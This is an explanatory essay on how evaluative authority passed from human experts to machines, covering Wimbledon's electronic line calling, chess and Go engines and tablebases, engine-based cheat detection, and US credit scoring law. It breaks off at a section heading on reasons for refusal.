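# Historical cases where evaluative authority passed from human experts to machines

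## What it means for a machine to take over a judgment

Evaluative authority is the power to give a verdict that settles a question for other people, even those who would have judged differently. An appeal court has much more of it than a restaurant critic. For most of history only people and institutions held it, but machines now hold it too in several fields. A handover occurs when a machine's verdict comes to prevail over a human expert's in some class of cases.

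A machine has taken over a judgment when its verdict stands even though the human expert disagrees. Cases where they agree don't show which of them has authority, since either could be deciding the outcome. The machine's accuracy doesn't show this either. A machine can be right more often than every expert in its field and still have no authority if people ignore it whenever it disagrees with them. A rule can also give a mediocre machine the final decision.

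The main cases differ on this test. Chess and Go players now defer to engines, programs that search possible continuations and rate the resulting positions, even where strong humans would have preferred another move. Lenders let a credit score, a number computed from an applicant's borrowing record, outweigh a loan officer's impression. Such decisions rarely belonged to one person, though, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that automating them replaces an institution's rules as well as individual judgment. On some airliners, envelope protection software stops or discourages commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. In criminal sentencing, a judge may see the score from a risk assessment instrument, which estimates the chance that a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date, but the judge still decides the sentence. Some critics oppose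 even this use, and *Justice by Algorithm* argues that algorithms threaten the condemnation a sentence expresses even when they only advise. The newest case is the AI judge, an AI model that scores the work of other AI systems.

### Measuring, predicting, evaluating, deciding

The word "judgment" covers four activities, and a machine can take over one of them without the others. Measuring establishes a fact, such as where a ball touched the ground. Predicting estimates something that has not happened yet, such as whether a borrower will miss payments. Evaluating means comparing the fact or forecast with a criterion to reach a verdict, such as "out", "good risk" or "the better move". Deciding means choosing what to do about the verdict, such as awarding a point, refusing a loan or offering one at a higher rate.

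In tennis the four run together. A ball that lands four millimetres beyond the line is out, the rules turn "out" into a lost point, and nobody has any choice left to make. Whoever controls the measurement therefore controls the point. (Even the measurement has some estimation in it, because camera systems capture the ball in separate images and reconstruct its path from them.)

A forecast of rearrest does not determine how much punishment a crime deserves. A court that sets a sentence directly from the forecast is making its own assumption about what sentences are for. Much of the dispute over machine judgment concerns tools that do one job well, such as forecasting, and that people then trust to do another, such as sentencing.

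### Degrees of authority

Authority also comes in degrees.

| Degree | What happens when expert and machine disagree |
|---|---|
| Advice | The expert's verdict stands, and the expert owes nobody a reason |
| Default | The machine's verdict stands if nobody acts, but the expert may freely replace it |
| Binding unless overridden | The machine's verdict stands unless a named person sets it aside on a permitted ground |
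| Final | The machine's verdict stands, and nobody in the procedure can set it aside |

To override a verdict is to set it aside. Machines can also override people, as when flight software sets aside a pilot's command.

Whether a machine has as much authority in practice as it does on paper depends on who accepts it. The experts have to work with it or make way for it. An institution has to adopt it and answer for its mistakes. The people it judges have to put up with the results, and the law can require, permit or forbid its verdicts. These parties do not always accept a machine at the same pace, and in tennis they did so at quite different speeds.

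### Line calls in tennis

Tennis traditionally used line judges, or line umpires, to call balls out. The International Tennis Federation's *Rules of Tennis* (2026) still provide for them. The chair umpire has the final say on questions of fact, but may overrule a line umpire only when sure of a clear mistake, and must do so immediately and never because a player protested. A line umpire's call was therefore already binding unless overridden, so the degrees in the table also describe authority between two people.

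Tennis first used ball tracking to review line calls that players disputed. At the Hopman Cup in Perth, around New Year 2006, players at an elite event could for the first time challenge a call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system settle it. The US Open followed that year, and The Independent's *Wimbledon to replace line judges with electronic system from next year* (2024) dates Hawk-Eye's arrival on certain Wimbledon courts to 2007. Under the current rules, a player gets three unsuccessful challenges per set, with one more in a tie-break, and any number of successful ones. The chair umpire can refuse a late or unreasonable request, but once a review happens, its outcome becomes the chair umpire's decision and nobody can appeal it. If the system cannot determine the result, the original call stands.

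In this mixed arrangement, the human call stood by default, and the machine's ruling was final on the few balls that a player contested. The umpire did not weigh the machine's result against her own judgment. Each successful challenge publicly showed the machine overruling a person. This was persuasive evidence in the machine's favour, but the sample was lopsided because bad calls that no player disputed were never reviewed.

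Machines in tennis then went from deciding appeals to making the original calls. Reuters' *Tennis-Out! Wimbledon calls time on line judges in favour of electronic system* (2024) describes how live electronic calling began as an experiment in Milan in 2017, spread during the pandemic, and was due to cover every event on the men's ATP Tour from 2025. The Australian Open and the US Open were both using it on all their courts by 2021. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025, after 147 years, and BBC's *Wimbledon brings in electronic line calling for 2025* described the change as forced by the ATP's decision. Crowley (2025) reported that the number of line judges there fell from 300 to 80, and that those who remained were to assist the chair umpires and step in if the system failed.

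Live calling removed both line judges and challenges, so players at Wimbledon can no longer contest a line call. The video reviews that the tournament announced in March 2026 cover only the chair umpire's own judgement calls, such as whether a ball bounced twice, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). Twenty years earlier, players had won the right to appeal from a person to a machine, and they can now use it only against calls made by a person.

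On 6 July 2025 the new arrangement broke down on Centre Court. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was a point away from winning a game at 4–4 in the first set when a backhand from Sonay Kartal of Britain landed long. No call came. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play and telephoned to find out whether the system was running. He then announced that it had been unable to track the point and ordered a replay, which Kartal won on her way to taking the game. "They stole the game from me," Pavlyuchenkova told him. (She won the match.)

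The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, blamed operator error. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that the club later found someone had switched off the tracking on part of the server's side of the court for a whole game. The system missed three calls in that time. Helwerth, who did not know the tracking was off, made two of those calls himself.

Under the rulebook, if the system fails to make a call, the chair umpire makes it, and the point is replayed only if the umpire cannot tell where the ball landed. Pavlyuchenkova said that Helwerth told her after the match he had seen the ball out. According to Sridhar (2025), the club said he had followed protocol. If her account is right, it is hard to reconcile with the club's, and the disagreement test gives an odd result, because the machine reached no verdict and the expert's verdict did not stand.

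Part of the trouble is that live calling announces only the balls that are out, so there is silence both when a ball is in and when the system is off. An umpire used to taking silence to mean "in" has to notice when it means the system is off. Pat Cash, a former champion, found it "mind-boggling" that Helwerth did not simply call the ball out. But doing so would have meant contradicting what looked at that moment like the machine's answer, and ruling against the home player on Centre Court. Pavlyuchenkova herself thought he was probably scared to make such a big decision.

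The dependence was plainer a year later. In June 2026 a system breakdown stopped sixteen Wimbledon qualifying matches for just over an hour, according to Diario Libre's *Se reanuda torneo de clasificación a Wimbledon tras avería en sistema* (2026). The players went to the locker rooms, although play could in principle have continued because the ITF's rules make the chair umpire responsible for any line that has no line umpire.

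Players and tournament organisers have differed over the switch to electronic line calling. Debbie Jevans, chair of the All England Club, said the players had wanted the technology. During Wimbledon in 2025, Emma Raducanu called some of its decisions "dodgy", and Iga Swiatek said she had doubts but had to trust the calls. The French Open has kept its line judges because its organisers consider electronic calling less reliable on clay than on grass or hard courts.

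### Criterion, outcome check and validation

A criterion is what a verdict has to be right about. In tennis line calls, it is whether the ball touched the line, and no player, umpire or tournament disputes that. Few other fields have such a narrow criterion. For a chess move, it is whether the move helps to win, and for a credit score, whether the borrower repays. People disagree about what the criterion for a criminal sentence is.

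An outcome check is a later event that shows, without relying on the judge, whether the verdict was right. A loan decision has one, because the borrower eventually pays or does not. A line call on grass or hard court mostly lacks one, because the ball leaves little trace. On clay the ball leaves a mark, which is why arguments there are fiercer. EssentiallySports' *US Open Introduces Crucial Change as Electronic Line-Calling Faces Scrutiny* describes how Elena Rybakina pointed to a mark that she believed proved a call wrong at the 2026 Madrid Open, and the umpire refused to override the system.

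Ball marks on clay are weaker evidence than they look. The sport's testing standard, the Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), warns that a bounce can disturb clay the ball never touched, leaving a mark larger than the true area of contact. This is a fair reason to distrust the mark, but whether the machine is reliable on clay has to be shown with separate evidence.

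The evidence for a scoring system comes from validation, which means testing it on cases it was not built from and repeating the test as conditions change. The tennis standard for line-calling systems requires testers to fire balls from a cannon so that they land within 100 mm of a line, at least ten at each of five or more places on court, and to compare the system's readings with calibrated high-speed video. At the top level, Gold, the average discrepancy on any one line may not exceed 5 mm and no single discrepancy may exceed 10 mm. The system must then pass tests in staged play and practice matches, followed by a "shadow" tournament, where it runs in the background while human officials make the calls. It can make calls in a live event only after that, with line umpires and a review system as back-up. Hard, grass and clay courts need separate tests.

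Passing once is not enough. Officials can repeat the accuracy check before a tournament, scoring a Gold system with this formula:

Accuracy Score = 10 × (A + T + W) / √n

Here A is the average discrepancy in millimetres, T the number of shots on which the system was more than 10 mm off, W the number of wrong in-or-out decisions (outside a 5 mm tolerance), and n the number of shots. The system passes if its score after 30 shots is below 10, so A + T + W must be less than about 5.5. A system with an average error of 3 mm, one shot more than 10 mm off and one wrong decision scores 9.1 and passes. With a second wrong decision it scores 11, and the testers move to a fourth place on court for at least ten more shots. A system that still fails risks a "strike", and three active strikes suspend its classification.

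The standard also limits errors in use. A Gold system that only reviews challenged calls is allowed one missed or wrong call per 120 hours of operation, while one that makes every call live is allowed one per 12 hours. The looser limit for the system with more authority makes sense because it has to judge many more bounces and has around 0.15 seconds to call each one, whereas a review system may take ten seconds on average to show its replay.

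None of this would have caught the Centre Court failure, which was not a measurement error. The club said afterwards that it still had full confidence in the tracking's accuracy, and it may well have been right. Validating the instrument does not test whether the operators will keep it switched on, or whether the umpire will know if they don't. The 2026 standard does, however, require a Gold system that replaces line umpires to show its status to the chair umpire.

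### AI judges

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it), that scores, ranks or approves the output of AI systems. Typically a developer gives it a task, one or more answers and written marking instructions, and it returns a grade or a preference. In 2026 developers use AI judges to mark open-ended answers in benchmark tests, to supply the ratings other models learn from in training, to screen replies before users see them, and to monitor software agents for actions outside their instructions. Especially in training, the score commonly takes effect without anyone reading the answer, which makes it at least a default in the sense of the table above. The Wimbledon line-calling system is not an AI judge. Some news reports called it AI, but according to Front Office Sports the club insists that it is not and that it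 needs human operators. The disagreement test applies to both, but a line-calling system has to get a single physical fact right, while an AI judge may have to decide which of two essays is better.

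## Chess and Go engines: verdicts that can be tested by playing on

Players who disagree about a chess or Go position can play it out, and a player who doubts a machine's evaluation can play the position against the machine. Tennis line calls on grass mostly lack such a test, because nobody can replay the ball's bounce. Playing on is only a rough check, however, and the rules of chess do not always reward what it would show.

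### How an engine arrives at a score

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game because there are too many. Instead, it searches the legal moves from the current position, the replies to them, and so on to some depth, then uses an evaluation function to give the position at the end of each line a numerical score. The mathematician Claude Shannon proposed formal criteria for evaluating chess moves in 1949, and for decades programmers wrote evaluation functions by hand. They counted a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as about 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, with adjustments for factors such as the safety of the king. Most leading engines now score positions with a neural network trained on millions of example positions.

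Suppose White can choose between two moves, A and B. After A, Black has two replies, which the evaluation function scores at +2 and −1 (a plus favours White). After B, Black's replies score +0.5 and +0.3. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.3. The engine recommends B and reports +0.3, even though the highest score, +2, comes after A. Real engines do this over millions of positions a second and skip branches that cannot change the answer.

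Chess engines traditionally expressed the score in pawns, so +0.3 meant an advantage worth about a third of a pawn. This was a convention, so no game result could prove it wrong. Since late 2022, Stockfish, the strongest free chess engine, has scaled its scores so that +1 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent under its developers' test conditions. Go programs give a winning percentage directly. Anyone can check these winning chances by starting a few thousand games from positions with the same score and counting the wins.

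A single game is much weaker evidence. If an amateur takes the side the engine rates as worse and loses to the engine, the loss reflects the amateur's weakness at least as much as the position. A fair test needs equal opponents and many games. Even then, the result depends on who is playing. The favored side may win half the games between two engines, while two humans usually draw the same position because the win requires a sequence of moves no human would find.

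### Working backwards from checkmate

Computers can evaluate chess positions exactly when few pieces are left. An endgame tablebase is a database that covers every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces and records whether each one is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. It usually also records how long the win takes. A computer fills in the database by working backwards from checkmate.

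King and queen against king is small enough to follow by hand. Files run from a to h and ranks from 1 to 8, so c8 is on the edge of the board farthest from White. The label in the first column is the number of single moves, by either side, left before mate.

| Label | To move | White | Black | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | King c6, queen d7 | King d8 | Black is in check and has no legal move |
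| 0 | Black | King c6, queen b7 | King b8 | The same |
| 1 | White | King c6, queen h7 | King d8 or b8 | Moving the queen to d7 or b7 gives mate |
| 2 | Black | King c6, queen h7 | King c8 | The only legal moves are to b8 and d8, and both lead to a 1 |
| 3 | White | King c5, queen h7 | King c8 | Moving the king to c6 reaches the 2 |

The computer labels a position a win for the side to move if any move leads to a position already labelled a loss for the opponent. It labels a position a loss if every legal move leads to a position already labelled a win for the opponent. It repeats these steps until no new labels appear. The remaining positions are draws, either because the defender can capture the queen or because the position is stalemate.

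This ending has fewer than 37,200 arrangements once the program ignores mirror images. Each additional piece multiplies the number by roughly sixty. The seven-piece tables, completed in 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions. The eight-piece tables remain unfinished, and a chess game begins with 32 pieces.

An engine's score is a forecast, while a tablebase entry is a proof, provided that the program that computed it has no bugs. Guy Haworth notes in *Strategies for Constrained Optimisation* that the computer results available by 1988 were plentiful but came from a single source. Huntington and Haworth (2015) warn in *Depth to mate and the 50-move rule* that such results are not self-evidently correct and that errors can be subtle. To check a table, someone else can compute it independently, or a second program can confirm that every entry agrees with its neighbours. This validation needs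 no new cases because the table already contains all of them.

### The fifty-move rule

In ordinary tournament chess, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Ruy López, a Spanish priest and leading player, suggested the limit in 1561. Haworth thinks he may have wanted to help fellow professionals who played for wagers in coffee houses. Hashemi (2023), an international arbiter, explains the limit's purpose in the history *The Saving 75-move rule*: "The game needs a result in a definite expected time!"

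Human analysts showed before computers did that some winnable endings take more than fifty moves, contrary to what players had long believed. *Chess: the 50-move Rule* reprints a query from a reader who cited an 1891 analysis in which two knights needed 70 or 75 moves to beat a pawn. The reader asked whether an umpire could call such a game drawn.

Accounts differ on when FIDE, the international chess federation, first made exceptions to the fifty-move rule. Hashemi gives 1928, when FIDE allowed twice the number of moves that theory required. For rook and bishop against rook, that meant 132 moves, because analysts thought the win took 66, though it takes at most 59. Haworth says FIDE first allowed the rule to vary in 1974. The earlier date seems likelier because Hashemi cites a FIDE code published in 1944. Hashemi and Haworth agree that by 1984 the laws allowed 100 moves in a few endings.

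In 1983 the endgame magazine EG reported a result from Belle, the chess machine of Ken Thompson, a Bell Labs computer scientist and co-creator of Unix. By then Thompson had been computing endings for several years. Belle found that two bishops win against a knight, apart from some short draws, and that the win could take 66 moves without a capture. A defensive set-up that had been thought a possible safe draw since the nineteenth century turned out to lose. EG concluded that this ending, too, required an amendment to the fifty-move rule.

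More results followed, and in 1989 FIDE replaced its 100-move allowances with 75 moves for six endings. For each ending, the table gives the longest stretch without a capture or pawn move that a win can require. These figures come from Haworth's 2000 paper, except the one for two knights, which comes from Haworth (2003), in *Endgames' EGTs causing rule changes*. The last two columns, from Huntington and Haworth, show what share of theoretical wins a fifty-move limit turns into draws.

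| Ending | Longest stretch (moves) | Wins lost, attacker to move | Wins lost, defender to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bishops against knight | 66 | 21% | 48% |
| Two knights against pawn | 82 | 26% | 47% |
| Queen against two bishops | 71 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| Queen against two knights | 63 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Queen and pawn against queen | 71 | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Rook and bishop against rook | 59 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

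(FIDE's exception for queen and pawn covered only pawns on the seventh rank, and the figures here cover all of them.)

The list fitted the facts badly. The fifty-move limit hardly affects three of the six endings. Even 75 moves were too few for some wins with two knights against a pawn. Bishop and knight against knight can take 77 moves and got no exception. However, these percentages count every position in the table equally, and most of those positions will never arise in a game.

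In 1991 Lewis Stiller, a computer scientist, found that a rook and bishop could need 223 moves to beat two knights. FIDE "gave up the chase", in Haworth's words, and in 1992 restored the fifty-move limit for every ending. Hashemi mentions a version of the 1992 rules that still permitted exceptions announced in advance, but by 2001 there were none. In *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (1996), Stiller reported a win requiring 243 moves, and Hashemi gives 545 as the record in 2013. Since July 2014 a second rule has ended the game after 75 moves without a capture or pawn move, even if neither player claims a draw.

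FIDE changed its view of whether the rules should make room for the 223-move win, though nobody disputes that the win exists. The choice depends on what tournaments are for. An attacker who cannot make progress in fifty moves may have a won position but has not shown an ability to win it, and meanwhile the defender gets tired and the next round has to start. The fifty-move rule can also turn an obvious win into a draw. At the World Rapid Championship in December 2024, Hikaru Nakamura was one move from checkmating Alexander Donchenko, whose only legal move allowed the mate. Donchenko instead called the arbiter and successfully claimed a draw, because exactly fifty moves had passed since the last capture or pawn move.

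Haworth objects that the rule "foreshortens the domain of chess itself" by denying players complex wins, but he accepts that defenders' welfare and tournament schedules are real concerns. He argues for waiving the rule in computer-assisted play, where a player can demonstrate the win quickly and neither side tires. He and FIDE differ little on human tournaments.

Correspondence chess meets most of his conditions. Its players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them consult engines. Once seven or fewer pieces remain, its rules let a player claim a win or a draw by citing a tablebase, and the fifty-move limit no longer applies. A player can therefore win a position that takes 80 moves without a capture or pawn move. Players call this a "cursed win", because it would be a draw over the board. The tablebase has final authority in the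 strict sense, because the claim ends the game.

An exact endgame table can still recommend a move that throws away a win if it ignores the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Most tables record the distance to mate or to the next capture or promotion. Haworth describes an ending with queen and pawn against queen in which 49 such moves have already been played. Pushing the pawn on the fiftieth resets the count and keeps the win. Both kinds of table recommend a king move, which would be correct without the rule but here lets the opponent claim a draw. Always heading for the next capture or pawn move as fast as possible can also fail. In another of Haworth's positions, this policy gives away the queen, misses a mate in four and enters an ending that needs 52 moves without a capture or pawn move.

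Haworth's solution is a new measure, "depth by the rule" or DTR. It is the smallest limit under which the attacker could still win without risking a draw claim. If DTZ is the number of moves to the next capture, pawn move or mate, then:

Attacker to move: DTR = max(DTZ, lowest DTR among the winning moves)

Defender to move: DTR = max(DTZ, highest DTR among the replies)

If the next capture is ten moves away but every winning line then leads to an ending with a DTR of 66, the position also has a DTR of 66. It is a draw under a fifty-move rule and a win under a seventy-move rule.

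### How chess players came to defer to engines

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) describes how the second game astonished Kasparov and other grandmasters. The machine built up a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay, a patient style that people did not expect from a computer. Kasparov accused IBM of cheating and maintained the charge for nearly twenty years. Analysts soon argued that he could have drawn the game from the position in which he resigned.

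The result of a six-game match does not settle whose judgment of a particular position is better, and a champion could lose through nerves or exhaustion, which do not affect a computer. Players came to defer to engines in analysis more gradually, as programs that ran on ordinary computers became stronger than any human. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. A player who disagreed with such a program's verdict could test it at home, at no cost, by playing on from the position against the program. Chess players did not have to trust a testing laboratory the way tennis players do.

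Today a commentator who thinks White is better will usually check with an engine before saying so, and broadcasts show the engine's score in a bar beside the board, though no rule requires either. Under the degrees of authority set out earlier, an engine is only advisory in analysis, but analysts almost always accept its verdict. It has no status during a tournament game, because the players may not consult one. A win counts in full even if it came from a move that every engine rates as a mistake.

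### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more of the board than the opponent. Go has no equivalent of counting pieces in chess, so it is hard to write an evaluation function by hand, and programs were weak for a long time. The strongest players were the authority on what counted as a good move. Beheim (2025) gives an example in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the best players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in a standard opening. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards.

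AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, combined a search with two neural networks, one that suggested plausible moves and one that estimated who would win. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1. Commentators at first wondered whether its 37th move in the second game was an error. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000. The search still rated the move highly, and AlphaGo won the game.

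Lee said afterwards, "It made me question human creativity." In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Gobet and Sala recount that within months AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, beat that version 89–11.

Game records can help show whether humans then learned from the machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first sixty moves of each game. The study used KataGo, a free program of superhuman strength, to choose the best move in each position and estimate the chances of winning after that move and after the human's. The quality of the human move was 100% minus the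 difference. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the human's gave 49%, the human move scored 97%. The analysis involved about 58 billion simulated game patterns.

Move quality stayed roughly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The team also marked the first novel move in each game, meaning the first to create a sequence no earlier game had followed. In their regression, these novel moves improved by about 1.11 percentage points after superhuman programs arrived, while other moves improved by about 0.60. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on average, and the gap shrank to about 0.09. Professionals also began leaving known sequences earlier in the game.

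The team concluded that memorising the computer's moves cannot fully explain the improvement in human play. About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and move quality still rose when the team excluded them. It also rose on moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had reached sequences never seen before, and on replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line. The team left open whether novelty caused the improvement or merely accompanied it.

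A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in those years. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes a study with something closer to a control group. Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports work by Choi and colleagues, in which the gain began after a free engine appeared in early 2017, reached two percentage points in less than two years, and was larger for younger players. These findings make the programs' influence hard to doubt.

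The study's measure of move quality is its weaker part. A rise in measured quality means that humans played closer to the moves KataGo rates highly, so the study could not detect a mistake that KataGo shares with the players who learn from it. The study relies on KataGo's judgment, and the engine's wins against strong opponents are good reason to trust that judgment on average, though some unusual strategies beat superhuman Go programs.

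Openings changed less than talk of a revolution suggests. Beheim examined the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but in the most recent years the yearly change was back at its pre-AlphaGo level. He found no new clusters of openings, whereas a burst of them had appeared in the early twentieth century. The rate of change in moves three to five also jumped and then fell back. His results are compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings because a game can begin with two ordinary moves and become new by the tenth. Much of what professionals learned from the machines concerned later play, such as when to invade a corner.

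### Fortresses and moves nobody can explain

A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break, however many extra pieces it has. Engines have often misjudged fortresses. The evaluation function counts the extra pieces and the search finds no way for the advantage to disappear, so the score stays high even though the stronger side makes no progress. In 2017 the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, publicised such a position. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a king and four pawns, but a wall of blocked pawns shuts in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. Engines of the time gave Black a crushing advantage.

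When an engine wrongly scores a fortress as winning, playing on exposes the error, because fifty moves pass without a capture or pawn move and the game is drawn. A human who suspects a fortress can also check whether the score is rising, since a real advantage should eventually lead to progress. But human intuition about fortresses is no more reliable in general. Belle showed that two bishops can beat a lone knight in a position that experts had long considered a fortress.

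Tablebases have the reverse problem, because their verdicts are right but nobody can explain them. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and chess writer, played through one of the longest wins with rook and knight against two knights and called it "an eerie experience". He thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than a beginner. The only reason for a tablebase move is that every alternative is worse, and checking that would mean checking the table.

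This hardly matters to a player who only wants to know whether a move works, but a player who wants to use the idea again next week needs something that carries over to a different position. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats move 37 as an example of knowledge that machines have and people lack, and tries to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor program for several games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) reports that chess grandmasters could apply concepts taken from an AI system after seeing only a few examples.

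### Using an engine to judge a player

In 1997 Kasparov suspected that the machine was getting help from a person, but the usual suspicion now is that a player is getting help from a machine. A phone can beat any grandmaster, so secretly checking one even once may decide a game. Online platforms and chess federations therefore compare players' moves with an engine's to detect cheating.

Counting how often a player's moves match an engine's does not work as a test for cheating, because some moves are forced, strong players agree with engines more often than weak ones, and easy positions raise everyone's agreement. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who has worked with FIDE, instead uses a statistical model that predicts how often a player of a given rating would choose the engine's move in each position. He then measures how far the player's actual agreement exceeds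 the prediction.

As a simplified example, suppose the model predicts a 50% match rate over 200 positions, which is 100 matches. If the positions are independent, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A player with 125 matches is therefore about 3.5 standard deviations above expectation, a result an honest player would reach roughly once in 4,300 tournaments.

Among 20,000 honest performances, officials should expect four or five results at least this extreme. Whether a flagged player probably cheated depends on how many real cheats are in the pool, which nobody knows. A result that means little on its own becomes much stronger evidence when officials already had a separate reason to look at that player, such as a concealed device or odd behaviour at the board.

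The baseline for this comparison also shifts as players learn from engines. Players prepare their openings with engines, so an honest player may reproduce twenty engine moves from memory. Brinkmann and colleagues note that agreement between human Go moves and an AlphaGo-like program has risen steeply since 2017. A model that relies on older games would flag some of that learning as suspicious. A careful cheat who takes help on only one or two critical moves barely changes the statistics.

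The best-known dispute began in September 2022, when Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis after losing to the American Hans Niemann. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he had admitted. Niemann acknowledged cheating in some online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating over the board. That October, Chess.com, the largest playing site, published a report concluding that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Niemann contested the claim in a lawsuit that the parties settled in 2023. Neither the report nor Regan's analysis found statistical proof that he had cheated over the board. In December 2023 FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason.

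The accusers in that affair wanted to know where Niemann's moves came from. Everyone could accept the engine's evaluation of the moves, but an engine has no special ability to identify their source. Playing on cannot settle the question either. If Niemann had lost his next twenty games, his accusers could have said that he had stopped cheating, and his defenders that he was under strain. Unless someone confesses or an arbiter finds a device, no result can confirm or refute the accusation, and a player who did not cheat cannot prove it.

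## Credit scoring: a standard written into law and checked against defaults

Checking a credit decision against repayment takes longer than checking a chess evaluation by playing on from the position, and it is possible only for loans the lender made. Repayment records still gave statisticians data for fitting formulas. From the 1950s, lenders used such formulas to do much of the work of deciding who gets credit, and in the 1970s American regulators set requirements for a sound formula.

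### From past loans to a cutoff

A scorecard assigns points to facts about an applicant and adds them up. To build one, an analyst collects records of several thousand past loans, labels each good or bad (a loan is commonly labeled bad if a payment was 90 days late) and works out how strongly each fact on the original application distinguished the good loans from the bad.

Suppose 900 of a lender's last 1,000 loans were good and 100 were bad, which gives odds of 9 to 1. Half of the borrowers owned their homes, and 475 of those 500 repaid, at odds of 19 to 1. Of the 500 renters, 425 repaid, at odds of about 5.7 to 1. A common formula turns these odds into points:

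Points = 20 × log₂(odds for the group ÷ odds for all loans)

Homeowners gain 22 points and renters lose 13. Because the scale is logarithmic, the analyst can add up the points for different facts. By convention, each additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment.

Facts about people overlap, however. Homeowners also tend to be older and to have held their bank accounts for longer, so setting the points for each fact separately would count the same advantage several times. Analysts therefore estimate all the weights together, usually with logistic regression, which finds the weights that best fit the record of which loans went bad. They then test the scorecard on loans left out of the fitting.

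The card ranks applicants, but the lender has to choose the cutoff. If a good loan earns $200 and a bad one loses $3,000, lending is profitable only when the odds of repayment are better than 3,000 ÷ 200, or 15 to 1. A lender that knew only whether applicants owned their homes would accept the owners and refuse the renters, although 85% of the renters would have repaid. If it charged enough interest to earn $600 on each good loan, the break-even odds would fall to 5 to 1 and the renters would qualify on the same forecast, provided the higher rate did not itself cause more defaults.

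Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded Fair, Isaac and Company in California in 1956 and sold their first scoring system two years later. Early scorecards were typically built from one lender's loans and used only by that lender. The first modern FICO score, which drew on credit-bureau records and was available to any lender, appeared in 1989, according to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen's *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*.

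### What makes a scoring system sound in law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of rights under consumer-credit law. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and since 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for most of them.

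The ban on age discrimination was awkward for scoring, because age helps to predict repayment. The regulators' answer was to allow a lender to score age if its system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets four conditions for that status:

1. The data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
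2. The system's purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping down bad debts and operating costs.
3. The developers must build and validate it by accepted statistical principles and methods.
4. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

Every other way of evaluating applicants is a "judgmental system", whether a loan officer's impression or an untested points table. A lender may buy a scoring system that someone else developed, but it must validate the system on its own loans once it has enough of them. If the system fails that test, it loses its status for that lender, even if it still works for others.

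CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, part of the official commentary on the regulation, explains that a lender whose scorecard qualifies can give points for age directly, as long as applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many as the best-treated younger group. If the scorecard gives 10 points to people in their twenties and 25 to people in their forties, a seventy-year-old must get at least 25. A lender with a judgmental system may use age only to interpret other information, for example to recognise that a young applicant's short time in work is normal. A lender that combines a scorecard with a loan officer's review can count age directly only in the scorecard.

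The regulators thus gave lenders using a tested formula more freedom than those relying on a person's judgment. There is a reasonable case for this, because a loan officer's belief that young people are unreliable may be unchecked prejudice, while the scorecard's weight for youth comes from repayment records. But even a validated scorecard may not use race, religion or sex, or mark down applicants over 62 for their age, whatever the data show. The regulation did not require lenders to use scorecards.

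### Reasons for refusal

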